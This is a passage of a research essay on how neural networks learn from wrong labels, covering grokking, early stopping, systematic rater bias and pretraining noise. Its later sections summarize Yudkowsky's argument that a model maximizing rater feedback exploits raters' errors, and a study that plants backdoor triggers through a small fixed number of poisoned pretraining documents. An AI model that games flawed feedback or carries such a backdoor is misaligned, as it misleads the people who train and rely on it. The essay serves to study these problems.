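At this stage, the networks were memorizing the correct answers too. They soon reproduced the entire training set but still did badly on new entries, and they learned the rule much later. A correct answer had no advantage over a wrong one because the networks had not yet found the rule that connects the correct answers.

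Liu and Lu explain the order by comparing how much each training step helps an average example of each kind. Let G_c be the sum of the loss gradients from the N_c correctly labeled examples and G_n the sum from the N_n wrongly labeled ones. For small steps, the loss per example falls at rates proportional to

s_c = G_c · (G_c + G_n) / N_c and s_n = G_n · (G_c + G_n) / N_n.

They found that G_c and G_n partly oppose each other at the start of training, but both rates are positive and s_n is larger. They argue that when there are few wrong labels, the full-batch gradient pushes each one more strongly.

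Being rare is not enough to make wrong labels learned faster than correct ones. The conflict term G_c · G_n is negative, and because N_n is smaller than N_c, it slows learning more per wrong label than per correct label. Wrong labels can be learned faster only if ‖G_n‖²/N_n exceeds ‖G_c‖²/N_c. At the start, when the network gives every answer about the same probability, individual gradients should be similar in size, so the correct labels' gradients would have to cancel one another more than the wrong labels' gradients do.

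The structure of the addition table may explain such cancellation, though Liu and Lu do not test this explanation. Every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column, so 5 + 7 and 5 + 8 share a number but can't share an answer. If a network initially treats sums that share a number as similar, learning the correct label for one pushes it toward wrong answers for the others. Random wrong labels would conflict less, because they sometimes match by chance. This would also explain why the difference is larger when errors are rare, since each row then contains more correct labels that conflict.

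In image classification, by contrast, similar images usually share a label, so the gradients from the correctly labeled majority add up and dominate early training, as *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also concludes.

Liu and Lu also report a brief reversal on MNIST with full-batch training, where each epoch is a single step. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. After the second, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones, so the apparent reversal lasted one step.

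Chance can account for the higher match with the wrong labels. A network that gives the true digit for only 2.86% of images gives a wrong digit for the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine digits, it will match 97.14/9 = 10.79% of them by chance. Liu and Lu measured 10.75% after the first epoch with 20% of the labels wrong, where this calculation gives 10.79%. The network had started out worse than guessing, and there is no sign in the figures that it fitted wrong labels first. Liu and Lu limit the effect to the first few updates and say that correct structure dominates soon afterward. The evidence for a real reversal therefore comes from modular arithmetic.

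### Grokking and the cost of stopping too early

A network can memorize its training set long before it learns the rule, even when the data contain no errors. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It reached almost perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of having learned the rule until step 100,000, and its accuracy became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

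Early stopping would have prevented the network from learning the rule. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Stopping when the loss first rose would have left a network that could not do division at all, and waiting another 50,000 steps for an improvement would not have helped.

Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule in the time allowed. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other training changes tested.

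Wrong answers in the training data do not necessarily prevent grokking. When Power and colleagues assigned random answers to up to 3,000 training entries, the network always eventually reached 100% training accuracy, fitting the wrong answers too. Up to 1,000 such errors had little effect on whether it also learned the rule.

In some cases, further training removes errors the network has already memorized. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 35% of the answers randomized. Without weight decay, a network ended with nearly perfect accuracy on new entries while still reproducing the wrong training labels. With strong weight decay, the network gave the true answers even for mislabeled entries. Its training accuracy settled near 65%, roughly the share of correct labels, while its accuracy on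 new entries was 100%.

Doshi and colleagues describe two stages in such runs. The network first reaches high accuracy on both training and new entries, and then it unlearns the wrong labels. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights after the network has fitted the labels, and it gradually turns neurons that memorize individual entries into neurons that serve the general rule. A developer who stopped between the stages would keep errors that more training would have removed. With still stronger weight decay, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero, so the developer would have needed to stop before that happened.

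A network's outputs can also hide a rule that it has learned. For addition modulo 113, the expression

cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113)

is largest when c is the correct answer to a + b, for any whole-number frequency ω from 1 to 56. Adding up these waves for many frequencies gives a high score to the correct answer and low scores to the rest. Networks trained on the table develop neurons whose weights roughly follow such waves. Liu and Lu took each neuron in a trained network, found the strongest frequency in its output weights, and kept only that frequency in its input and output weights. Even when 80% of the training labels had been wrong, the filtered network answered new entries almost perfectly, although the unfiltered network did badly.

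This recovery depended on knowing the rule's form in advance. Liu and Lu also tried keeping whole neurons with large weights, which doesn't require that knowledge, but the improvement was much smaller. For most tasks, nobody knows the rule's form, so a developer could not count on recovering the rule from a network that had memorized the errors.

### What separates the two orders

The clearest difference between the two experiments is whether examples that look similar to the network also share an answer. Arithmetic alone does not cause the reversal, since Du and colleagues' models learned ordinary addition before the errors. Their models saw numbers as strings of digits, and a sum's first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. There were 16 possible pairs of first digits, each with about 2,500 training examples to support the correct pattern. In the modular table, learning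 one correct answer helps with others only after the network has found features that reflect the rule. But the two experiments also differ in network design, error rate and amount of data, and neither varies only how numbers are presented.

The effect of batch size is less certain. Liu and Lu argue that small batches weaken the early advantage of wrong labels, because a step that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch usually doesn't help fit those in the next, but they don't compare full-batch and small-batch runs that are otherwise the same. Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches favored the rule over the errors by the end of training. However, they kept the number of epochs roughly equal and adjusted the learning rate, so the networks with smaller batches also took more steps, each with a lower learning rate. Small batches don't guarantee that a network learns the rule first,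 since Power and colleagues observed grokking with batches of at most 512 examples.

These experiments also don't isolate the effect of repetition. Grokking took tens of thousands of epochs in some runs, while the digit classifier began to memorize errors after about ten. When the number of steps and the batch size are fixed, a smaller training set means both fewer distinct examples and more repetitions of each. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to hold the number of distinct examples constant while changing how often the network sees the mislabeled ones.

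## Errors that follow a pattern

A model has to memorize random errors one by one, but it can learn a systematic error as a rule. If raters tend to mark long answers as good, thousands of examples support the rule "long answers are good." Gradient descent learns that rule at a speed set by the rule's eigenvalue, which can be larger than the correct rule's.

### A bias toward long answers

Suppose raters score answers to technical questions and a model learns to predict the scores by least squares. Let correctness be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, let length be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and suppose the two are unrelated in the data. The designers want the score to equal correctness, but the raters give

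score = correctness + 0.3 × length.

These raters care much more about correctness than length. They give a short right answer 0.7 and a long wrong one −0.7.

Now let the length pattern have an eigenvalue of 1 and the correctness pattern one of 0.2. Such a gap is plausible, since length is visible on the surface of every answer, while a model may have no ready-made feature for whether a long calculation is right. With a step size of 1, the model's prediction after training for time t is

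(1 − e^(−0.2t)) × correctness + 0.3(1 − e^(−t)) × length.

At t = 3.5, the model has learned half of the correctness pattern and 97% of the bias. To keep the model from learning more than 10% of the bias, a developer would have to stop training by t = 0.105, when the model has learned only 2% of the correctness pattern.

Stopping early makes this model worse. Until about t = 1.1, it scores long wrong answers above short right ones, which the raters never do. The mean squared difference between its predictions and true correctness falls throughout training, from 1 to 0.09, so it is best to train to the end. The remaining 0.09 is the square of the raters' bias, and no stopping time removes it.

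Early stopping helps when the eigenvalues are swapped. The error falls to about 0.02 at t = 2.7 and then climbs back to 0.09. A developer who stops at the low point gets a model that has learned 93% of the correctness pattern and 42% of the bias.

| Correctness learned | Bias learned if the bias is five times as fast | Bias learned if correctness is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 2% |
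| 50% | 97% | 13% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 60% |

Even in the favorable case, early stopping reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the ratio is only 5, and learning 99% of the correct pattern and at most 10% of the errors requires a ratio of 44.

### Confusing one class with another

The type of error determines whether real training looks more like the good case or the bad one. In pair-flip noise, a simple kind of patterned error, every wrong label for a class points to the same other class, but which examples are mislabeled is random. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this in an extension of their digit experiment, relabeling some images of each digit as the next digit, so that 4 became 5 and 9 became 0.

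With 40% of the labels wrong, the network reproduced half of the pair-flip errors by about epoch 12, compared with epoch 20 for random errors at the same rate. After one epoch, it had already reproduced 21% of the pair-flip errors but less than 1% of the random ones.

Most of that early match came from a class-level rule the network had learned, that a 4 is often labeled 5, and not from memorization. After one epoch, the network gave the next digit for about 19% of all the images, whether or not they were mislabeled. After a correction for such matches, it reached the 10% mark at epoch 6.9 and the halfway mark at epoch 17.4, compared with epochs 12.0 and 20.2 for random errors. With 20% of the labels wrong, the corrected times for the two kinds of error were much closer.

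The difference comes from how far the correct label outnumbers each wrong one. If 40% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the correct label outnumbers any particular wrong label by 60 to 4.4. Under pair-flip noise, the ratio is 60 to 40. The correct label still has a majority, so there is still a window in which to stop. Across pair-flip rates from 10% to 40%, test accuracy averaged 18 points higher at the best epoch than at the last.

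### When errors take over a subgroup

Most labels in a class can be correct even when most labels in one of its subgroups are wrong. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) built an extreme case from CIFAR-10. They relabeled every airplane on the ground as an automobile, leaving the labels of those in the air unchanged. Only 2.7% of the training labels were wrong, but the network fitted the wrong ones at the start of training.

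Every airplane on the ground was mislabeled as an automobile, so no correctly labeled example contradicted that pattern. The guarantee from Li and colleagues therefore doesn't apply here.

Bai and colleagues then compared several kinds of error in a dataset with 20 broad classes, each made up of five subclasses. For the subclass errors, they changed labels in one subclass of each class to another class, for example labeling whales as fish instead of aquatic mammals. They recorded the best test accuracy at any point in training, which is what perfect stopping would achieve. After 300 epochs, they also froze all but the last layer of the network and retrained that layer on correct labels.

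| Errors (20% of labels) | Best test accuracy during training | Accuracy after retraining the last layer on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Random | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Dependent on the individual image | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Pair-flip | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Concentrated in one subclass | 68.5% | 81.7% |

Each subclass is a fifth of its class, so an error rate of 20% means relabeling the whole subclass. A network that got every image in those subclasses wrong and scored its usual 85.2% on the rest would have an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 85.2 = 68.2%, close to the measured 68.5%. Even with the best possible stopping point, the network therefore seems to have learned all of these errors.

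The last column shows that the damage was mostly in the output, since whales were still distinguishable from fish in the network's internal representations. Bai and colleagues used this finding to build a method that trains well past the usual stopping point, groups the images of each class by their internal representations, and treats the label of the largest group as correct. It then gives every other group the label of the class it most resembles. The method needs the largest group to have correct labels, so it can't repair a class that annotators get mostly wrong.

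### Mistakes that people make

Human mistakes fall somewhere between random errors and relabeled subclasses. For CIFAR-10N, the dataset of crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues generated synthetic errors that swapped classes at the same rates as the workers did, but on randomly chosen images. An ordinary network trained on a single worker's labels scored 4.5 to 6 percentage points lower than one trained on the synthetic labels. The gap was 9 points in a harder version, where 40% of the labels are wrong because it uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one.

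Wei and colleagues also tracked how many training images the network classified with more than 95% confidence. They concluded that networks memorize human mistakes more easily than synthetic ones, because people tend to mislabel images that are misleading.

In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) found that networks don't need to memorize some of these mistakes. They trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10N, each time leaving out a random 30% of a group of images that included the mislabeled ones. They then estimated how often a network outputs a given label when the image is in its training set and when it isn't.

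Both probabilities exceeded 60% noticeably more often for human mistakes than for synthetic errors. In those cases, the network would have given the wrong answer even without seeing the mislabeled example. These mistakes formed tight groups of similar images, such as deer labeled as horses. A network learns such errors as a general pattern, so it can learn them before it begins to memorize individual labels.

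Many other human mistakes behave like random errors. Bathula and Joshi saw the spread of gradients rise and fall on CIFAR-10N as it did with synthetic errors, and about 94 of the 100 examples that added most to the spread were mislabeled.

Methods that rely on early learning also do well on CIFAR-10N. Early-learning regularization, from Liu and colleagues, was 0.5 to 1.6 points more accurate with human errors than with the matching synthetic ones. An extended version, which adds a second network and blends training images, reached 94.4% when trained on one worker's labels, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training on the same labels. With no label errors, the extended version reached 95.4%. These results would be hard to achieve if networks learned most human mistakes before the correct answers.

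The same extended method lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes and about 40% wrong labels. It scored 66.7%, against 78.6% with correct labels, a loss of about 12 points. On the CIFAR-10N version with 40% errors, it lost only about 4. CIFAR-100N has a tenth as many images per class, which makes any error harder to outweigh. For some classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers also chose a particular wrong class more often than the right one. A few of the "errors" are debatable, as when the official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish" and the worker's is "man."

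In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) warn that early stopping may be less effective against label errors from the web. They replaced between 5% and 80% of the images in two datasets with images that a Google search had returned for the wrong class. Several people checked each image to confirm that its label was wrong. As training continued, accuracy fell well below its peak with random label flips but much less with web errors. On a dataset of 196 car models, it hardly fell at all with web errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn patterns first on these errors.

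A small fall may also occur because the errors do less damage overall. For networks trained from scratch on the cars, peak accuracy averaged 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with random flips. Many of the wrong web images show things outside the dataset's classes, so a network could memorize them without changing its answers on the test images. A developer would gain little from stopping early in either case, but only a reversed order of learning would mean that the model had already learned the errors.

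### The errors a network fits first

In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked whether errors that a network fits early do more harm than those it fits late. They gave wrong labels to 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using a standard procedure in which the chance of an error depends on the image. They then trained a network and noted when it first predicted each image's recorded label for two epochs in a row.

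This let them sort the mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest. They added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labeled images and trained networks from scratch on each combined set. All five training sets therefore had the same correct labels and error rate, about 12%. Test accuracy was lowest with the earliest group and rose as the errors came from later groups. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100.

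They also used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example raises or lowers the loss on other data, with positive numbers meaning harm. On correctly labeled images held out from training, the 4,000 earliest-learned errors had an average influence of 4.96, and the 4,000 latest-learned errors averaged 3.01. The earliest-learned correct examples averaged −2.22, so they helped.

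Yuan and colleagues call the harmful group "mislabeled easy examples." One is a photograph of an airplane against a large expanse of sea, labeled "ship." To find out why networks learn such errors quickly, they used CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong and measured how far each mislabeled image was from the centers of its wrong class and its true class in the network's internal representation. For mislabeled easy examples, the median ratio of wrong-class distance to true-class distance was 0.83, and 53.8% of the images were closer to the wrong class. For other mislabeled images, the median ratio was 3.92, and 5.4% were closer to the wrong class.

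These errors are a problem for any method that relies on what a network learns first. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) describes one such method, which trains a network repeatedly and each time discards the examples it learns last. Yuan and colleagues used it to keep 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images when 40% of the labels were wrong. Of the labels it kept, 4.6% were wrong when the errors were random and 12.5% when they depended on the image.

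Their remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to recheck the images learned early. It removes an image if the later network confidently predicts a different label and small changes to the image would barely affect the loss. When the label errors depended on the image, this removed 300 more images, 91% of them mislabeled, and test accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. Such a gain from removing so few images is consistent with the finding that these errors are unusually harmful.

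The study doesn't show whether the harm comes from early learning or from similarity. An airplane that looks like a ship is both quick to learn and likely to mislead the network about other airplanes over water, so learning it later might do just as much damage. The errors are also synthetic, and all the tests use images. For early stopping, the cause matters less than the fact that the errors learned before training stops are also the ones that do the most harm per error.

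### Shortcuts with correct labels

The sea behind the airplane is a shortcut, a feature that often appears with a class but doesn't define it. Networks can learn shortcuts before the intended features even when every label is correct. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam and colleagues (2020) trained networks on colored handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always appeared in its own color. A network trained to predict the digit first learned to rely on color, and its loss on the few digits in unusual colors rose early in training. A network trained to predict the color of the same images learned color directly, and the correlation between color and digit did little harm. The two tasks work like the two versions of the length example, with the fast and slow features swapped.

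A network may never learn the slower feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of a 0 or 1 to photographs of an automobile or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used only the digit. When they randomized the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles were still there.

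Systematic annotation errors make shortcuts harder to unlearn. If most 7s in a dataset are red, a model may learn to identify them by color. Each correctly labeled green 7 is evidence against that rule, and longer training or more such examples can weaken it. A rater who relies on the same shortcut as the model removes this evidence. Similarly, when raters approve confident wrong answers, examples that should reduce the model's reliance on confidence increase it.

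### Yudkowsky's argument about human raters

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that powerful AI will be very hard to align, partly because human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." The best prediction of what raters will say must therefore include their mistakes, and a better learning algorithm doesn't change this because the mistakes come from the raters. A system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns what they would reward instead of what they want. If it then searches for the outputs with the highest reward, it will favor cases that raters wrongly score highly. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximized its operators' rewards would kill them.

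The argument describes a model that has learned the feedback perfectly. In the length example, the fully trained model also has the whole bias, whichever pattern it learned faster. Early stopping might avoid this because it deliberately produces a model that is not the best predictor of the raters. It helps only if the model learns the correct pattern before the error, and an error being easy to describe doesn't determine that order. Division modulo 97 takes one line to define, yet the network in the grokking experiment learned it very late. Both a rater's bias and the correct pattern could likewise be easy to describe but slow to learn.

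One reply is that the correct concept may be simpler than the raters' version of it. To predict raters completely, a model has to learn both what a good answer is and where raters go wrong. Learning only what a good answer is takes less, so the model might learn that first. The addition models that Du and colleagues trained are consistent with this, since they learned to add before they learned the wrong answers and kept using the correct calculation afterward. The good results of early-learning methods on CIFAR-10N also support it.

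But a model can begin with a crude substitute for the correct judgment. The rule "confident answers score well" is shorter than an account of what makes a proof valid. The colored digits and the airplanes on the ground show that networks learn such substitutes when they are available. Raters also tend to make systematic mistakes on questions where quality is hard to judge, and a model may well be slow to learn what quality is on those same questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise a related worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a model trained to answer people's questions could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what a person would believe, and that the second might be simpler.

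A different reply is that a pretrained model may already have the correct concept, so feedback would only have to point to it. John Wentworth suggested in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a system trained to predict the world might form a concept of human values on its own. In terms of eigenvalues, pretraining would make the correct pattern faster to learn before any rater makes a mistake.

Pretraining helps with random errors. In Jiang and colleagues' car experiments, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised average peak accuracy under random flips from 53.8% to 70.0%. We have less reason to expect pretraining to help with systematic errors. When Yuan and colleagues trained a network on the 30,000 correctly labeled images first and then added the mislabeled ones, it still learned the easy errors faster than the rest. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing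 has presumably also learned what people find convincing, so pretraining could help it learn both the correct pattern and the pattern in the errors faster.

The subclass experiment shows that a network can learn the right concept and still give the wrong answer. The network's internal representations still separated whales from fish, but it classified whales as fish because it was trained on labels with that error. Training only the last layer on correct labels brought accuracy back to within 4 points of a network trained without errors. This suggests that a trusted set of labels can correct patterned errors that early stopping can't, at least when the network still represents the distinction. Experiments in which strong models learn from weaker models' labels test the same idea on language models.

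A third reply, that raters' different biases should partly cancel out, does not fully resolve the problem. Majority voting halved the error rate on CIFAR-10N, but the remaining mistakes still did more harm than random ones. Networks trained on the majority labels scored 4.4 points lower than networks trained on matching synthetic errors.

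## Training that sees each example once

The digit networks trained on the same 60,000 images 200 times, so they saw each wrong label repeatedly until they had memorized it. Language models usually see most of their text only once in pretraining, because developers have traditionally had so much of it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The next token in the document serves as the label, so a false or garbled passage acts as a set of wrong labels.

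### What a single pass converges to

If every step uses new examples from the same source, the average update follows the gradient of the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over everything the source could produce, including its errors. The model therefore moves toward the prediction that minimizes this loss.

For an input x, let q_j be the probability that a labeler gives it label j, and p_j the probability that the model gives that label. The expected cross-entropy loss on x is

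−Σ_j q_j ln p_j = −Σ_j q_j ln q_j + Σ_j q_j ln(q_j/p_j).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and is zero only when p_j = q_j for every label. With enough data and capacity, and a learning rate that shrinks toward zero, a model that reaches this minimum predicts the labelers' distribution of answers for each input. Repeated training on a fixed dataset has a different minimum because each input usually has a single recorded label. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1, even if the label is wrong.

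With a fifth of the digit labels wrong at random, the ideal single-pass model gives the true digit a probability of 80% and each wrong digit 2.2%. Its loss can't fall below 0.94, because nobody can predict which labels will be wrong. The wrong labels lower its confidence, but its top answer is always correct. If a model instead samples its answers from these probabilities, as language models often do, it will give a wrong digit 20% of the time.

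Systematic labeling errors can change a model's top answer. Suppose a fifth of all wolf photographs show snow, and annotators call 60% of the snowy wolves huskies but only 5% of the others. Then 16% of the wolf labels are wrong. A model that ignores the snow gives every wolf an 84% chance of being a wolf, so its top answer is always right. A model that uses the snow gives snowy wolves a 60% chance of being huskies, so its top answer is wrong for all of them. Training favors this second model because it has the lower expected loss.

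More data makes a model less likely to learn random labeling errors but more likely to learn systematic ones. Suppose a model gives the most common label it has seen for one kind of input, which has two possible labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its answer is wrong 6% of the time with five examples and 0.04% of the time with 25. If 60% are wrong, its answer is wrong 68% of the time with five examples, 85% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

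A single pass therefore largely removes the need to stop early against isolated random errors, because the model sees each one only once. It doesn't protect against systematic errors, because new examples keep repeating the same mistake. The pass ends when the text runs out, whether or not the model has learned those errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that any large body of text contains errors and half-truths, and argues that models would produce some falsehoods even if their training text contained none.

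### Random noise in pretraining

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on web text with random errors. At the highest error rate, half of the tokens it had to predict were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

This matches the derivation almost exactly. A model that can't predict which tokens will be random has to spread half of its probability over about 50,000 possible tokens. That halves the probability of each correct token, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The measured increase was 0.72. Each possible token gains only about 0.001% from the random half, and the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

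Peng and Jin trained longer on the noisier data so that every model saw the same amount of correct text. With a fixed training budget, adding random tokens would also have reduced that amount. The run was probably long enough to repeat the text many times, but they added new errors throughout training, so the same error should rarely have recurred.

They also compared gradients to see why the errors do so little harm. At the start of training, the gradients from two clean examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Gradients from corrupted examples had a similarity of about zero to each other and to the clean ones. With half the data corrupted, the combined clean gradient was 3.0 times as large as the combined noise in batches of four examples, and 3.8 times as large in batches of eight.

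That averaging has to happen within each batch as well as over the whole run. At the highest error rate, training did not converge until Peng and Jin made the batches twelve times as large. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) likewise found that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the data. They warn that the noise can still hurt performance on later tasks.

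Noise can also make training diverge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for less than one epoch. They repeated each setup with 20 random seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

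Noise drawn from only five different tokens caused more divergence than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and a model's depth affected divergence more than its width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. The models lacked a common component that stabilizes training by limiting the size of attention scores, so designs that include it may tolerate more noise. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would save a diverged run, but the problem is unstable training, not the gradual memorization that early stopping is meant to prevent.

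### Errors that agree with each other

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random and consistent errors in solutions to mathematics problems. Half of the worked solutions in the training text were correct. In one version of the text, the errors in the other half were random, and in another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The largest models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, were trained on less than half of the text, so they never reached a second epoch.

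Krestnikov measured how the models divided their probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96–99% |
| Random errors | 55–57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49–51% |
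| Errors chosen by a digit visible in the problem | 43–45% |

The models produced correct and incorrect solutions in nearly the same proportions as the training text. They slightly favored correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The random errors were spread over about 17 wrong solutions per problem, so the correct one was still far more likely than any single alternative.

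In the last row, the error depended on one digit of the problem, a pattern that a model could learn. The correct share fell below 50%, though the correct solution still beat the wrong one that the rule selected. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had shifted toward the false system or had only become less sure of the right answer.

Models usually prefer a consistent error to the correct answer once the error is in the majority. Krestnikov found that smaller models that saw their data many times gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false, and in 90% when 80% was false. A model that had fully learned the distribution would prefer the false answer in every pair in both cases.

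For a model to learn an error, the error needs to be in the majority only among inputs of some recognizable kind, as with the mislabeled airplanes on the ground. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in pretraining text to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant across model sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. A possible reason, based on the derivation, is that ordinary text seldom contains the trigger, so nearly every example that does contain it comes from the attacker, and adding clean text hardly changes what the model should predict when the trigger appears.

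### Slips and logical errors in worked solutions

Models also learn from step-by-step solutions, where one mistake can affect everything after it. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset and often lasts several epochs. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model for ten epochs on 20,000 arithmetic problems with written-out calculations.

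In some of the calculations, Havrilla and Iyer changed digits after the calculation was complete, so the later steps still followed from the correct values. The model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of the digits corrupted in every example, and failed completely only at 90%. If a corrupted digit always changes to one of the other nine at random, the correct digit appears 30% of the time at 70% corruption, against about 8% for each wrong digit. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the correct one can't be determined from the data.

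In other examples, the error was introduced during the calculation and carried through to the following steps. Performance collapsed on every task once the probability of such an error exceeded 0.5. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can overcome a local error by relying on earlier correct steps, which is much harder when the later steps all build on the error.

Two later studies fit this distinction. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy in a four-billion-parameter model when 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in its training data were corrupt. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On a puzzle about making a target number from a few given numbers, a small model improved from near zero to 16% accuracy with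 these solutions, and to 36% with ones that ended correctly. A wrong final answer is a poor guide to how many of the labels within a solution are wrong, because many of the failed solutions contained valid steps, which the model may have learned from.

### Text that appears more than once

A model can see the same text many times in a single pass over a dataset if the dataset contains duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier measurements that 6.7% of C4 and 18.6% of RealNews, two large text collections, consisted of exact duplicates. Removing duplicates cut word-for-word memorization by a factor of about ten. Duplicates also affect what the model converges to. If a thousand websites copy one false claim, the claim counts a thousand times in the distribution that the model learns to predict, although only one person made the mistake.

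Repeated documents can harm a language model even if they contain no errors. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller set of repeated documents. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when each repeated document appeared about 155 times. It then did only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67% as much computation. Repeating a larger set fewer times, or a smaller set more times, generally did less harm. A model a tenth of the size did worst at about 1,400 repeats, so the most harmful number of repeats is lower for larger models.

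Removing exact copies leaves paraphrases and translations in the training data. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from a document and its translation. In small models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as the language, but in more capable models they pointed in increasingly similar directions. For a capable model, the same false claim in ten different wordings may therefore act much like ten copies, so training on each document once becomes a weaker guarantee against repeating an error as models improve.

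A model can also retain something from text it has seen only once. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which small changes to a model's weights recovered complex sequences that had appeared once in training. *Memory Dial* (2026) tests a training method that deliberately strengthens memorization. As the method's strength increased, the loss on sequences that occurred once fell from 3.42 to 2.94, a smaller effect than for repeated sequences. A model trained in the ordinary way should retain less from a single exposure.

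Researchers disagree about when in a training run this kind of memory forms best. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* cites evidence that models better retain text seen later in training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a possible opposite effect, in which models better remember sequences seen earlier. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also finds that much memorization happens early, though its sample includes sequences that occur many times.

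Tests of memorization can also overstate it. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model completed a significant share of selected passages word for word, even though the researchers had removed every exact copy from its training data. Near-copies or predictable wording could explain this, so a verbatim completion doesn't prove that a model memorized a particular document.

### The order of learning within one pass

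The derivation describes where training ends up, but a real run stops before then. The equations for fast and slow patterns still apply to fresh data, with time measured by how much text the model has trained on. In the wolf example, a model may learn what wolves look like before it learns that snow changes the labels. There would then be a period when its top answer is right for every wolf, which more training would end. If snow is easier to learn than the shape of a wolf, or length easier than correctness, no such period exists. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can likewise lose accuracy before the end of their first epoch.

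During a large training run, a model can switch back and forth between kinds of answer. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one test, the model saw sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. It chose the correct answer over the next number in the sequence 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

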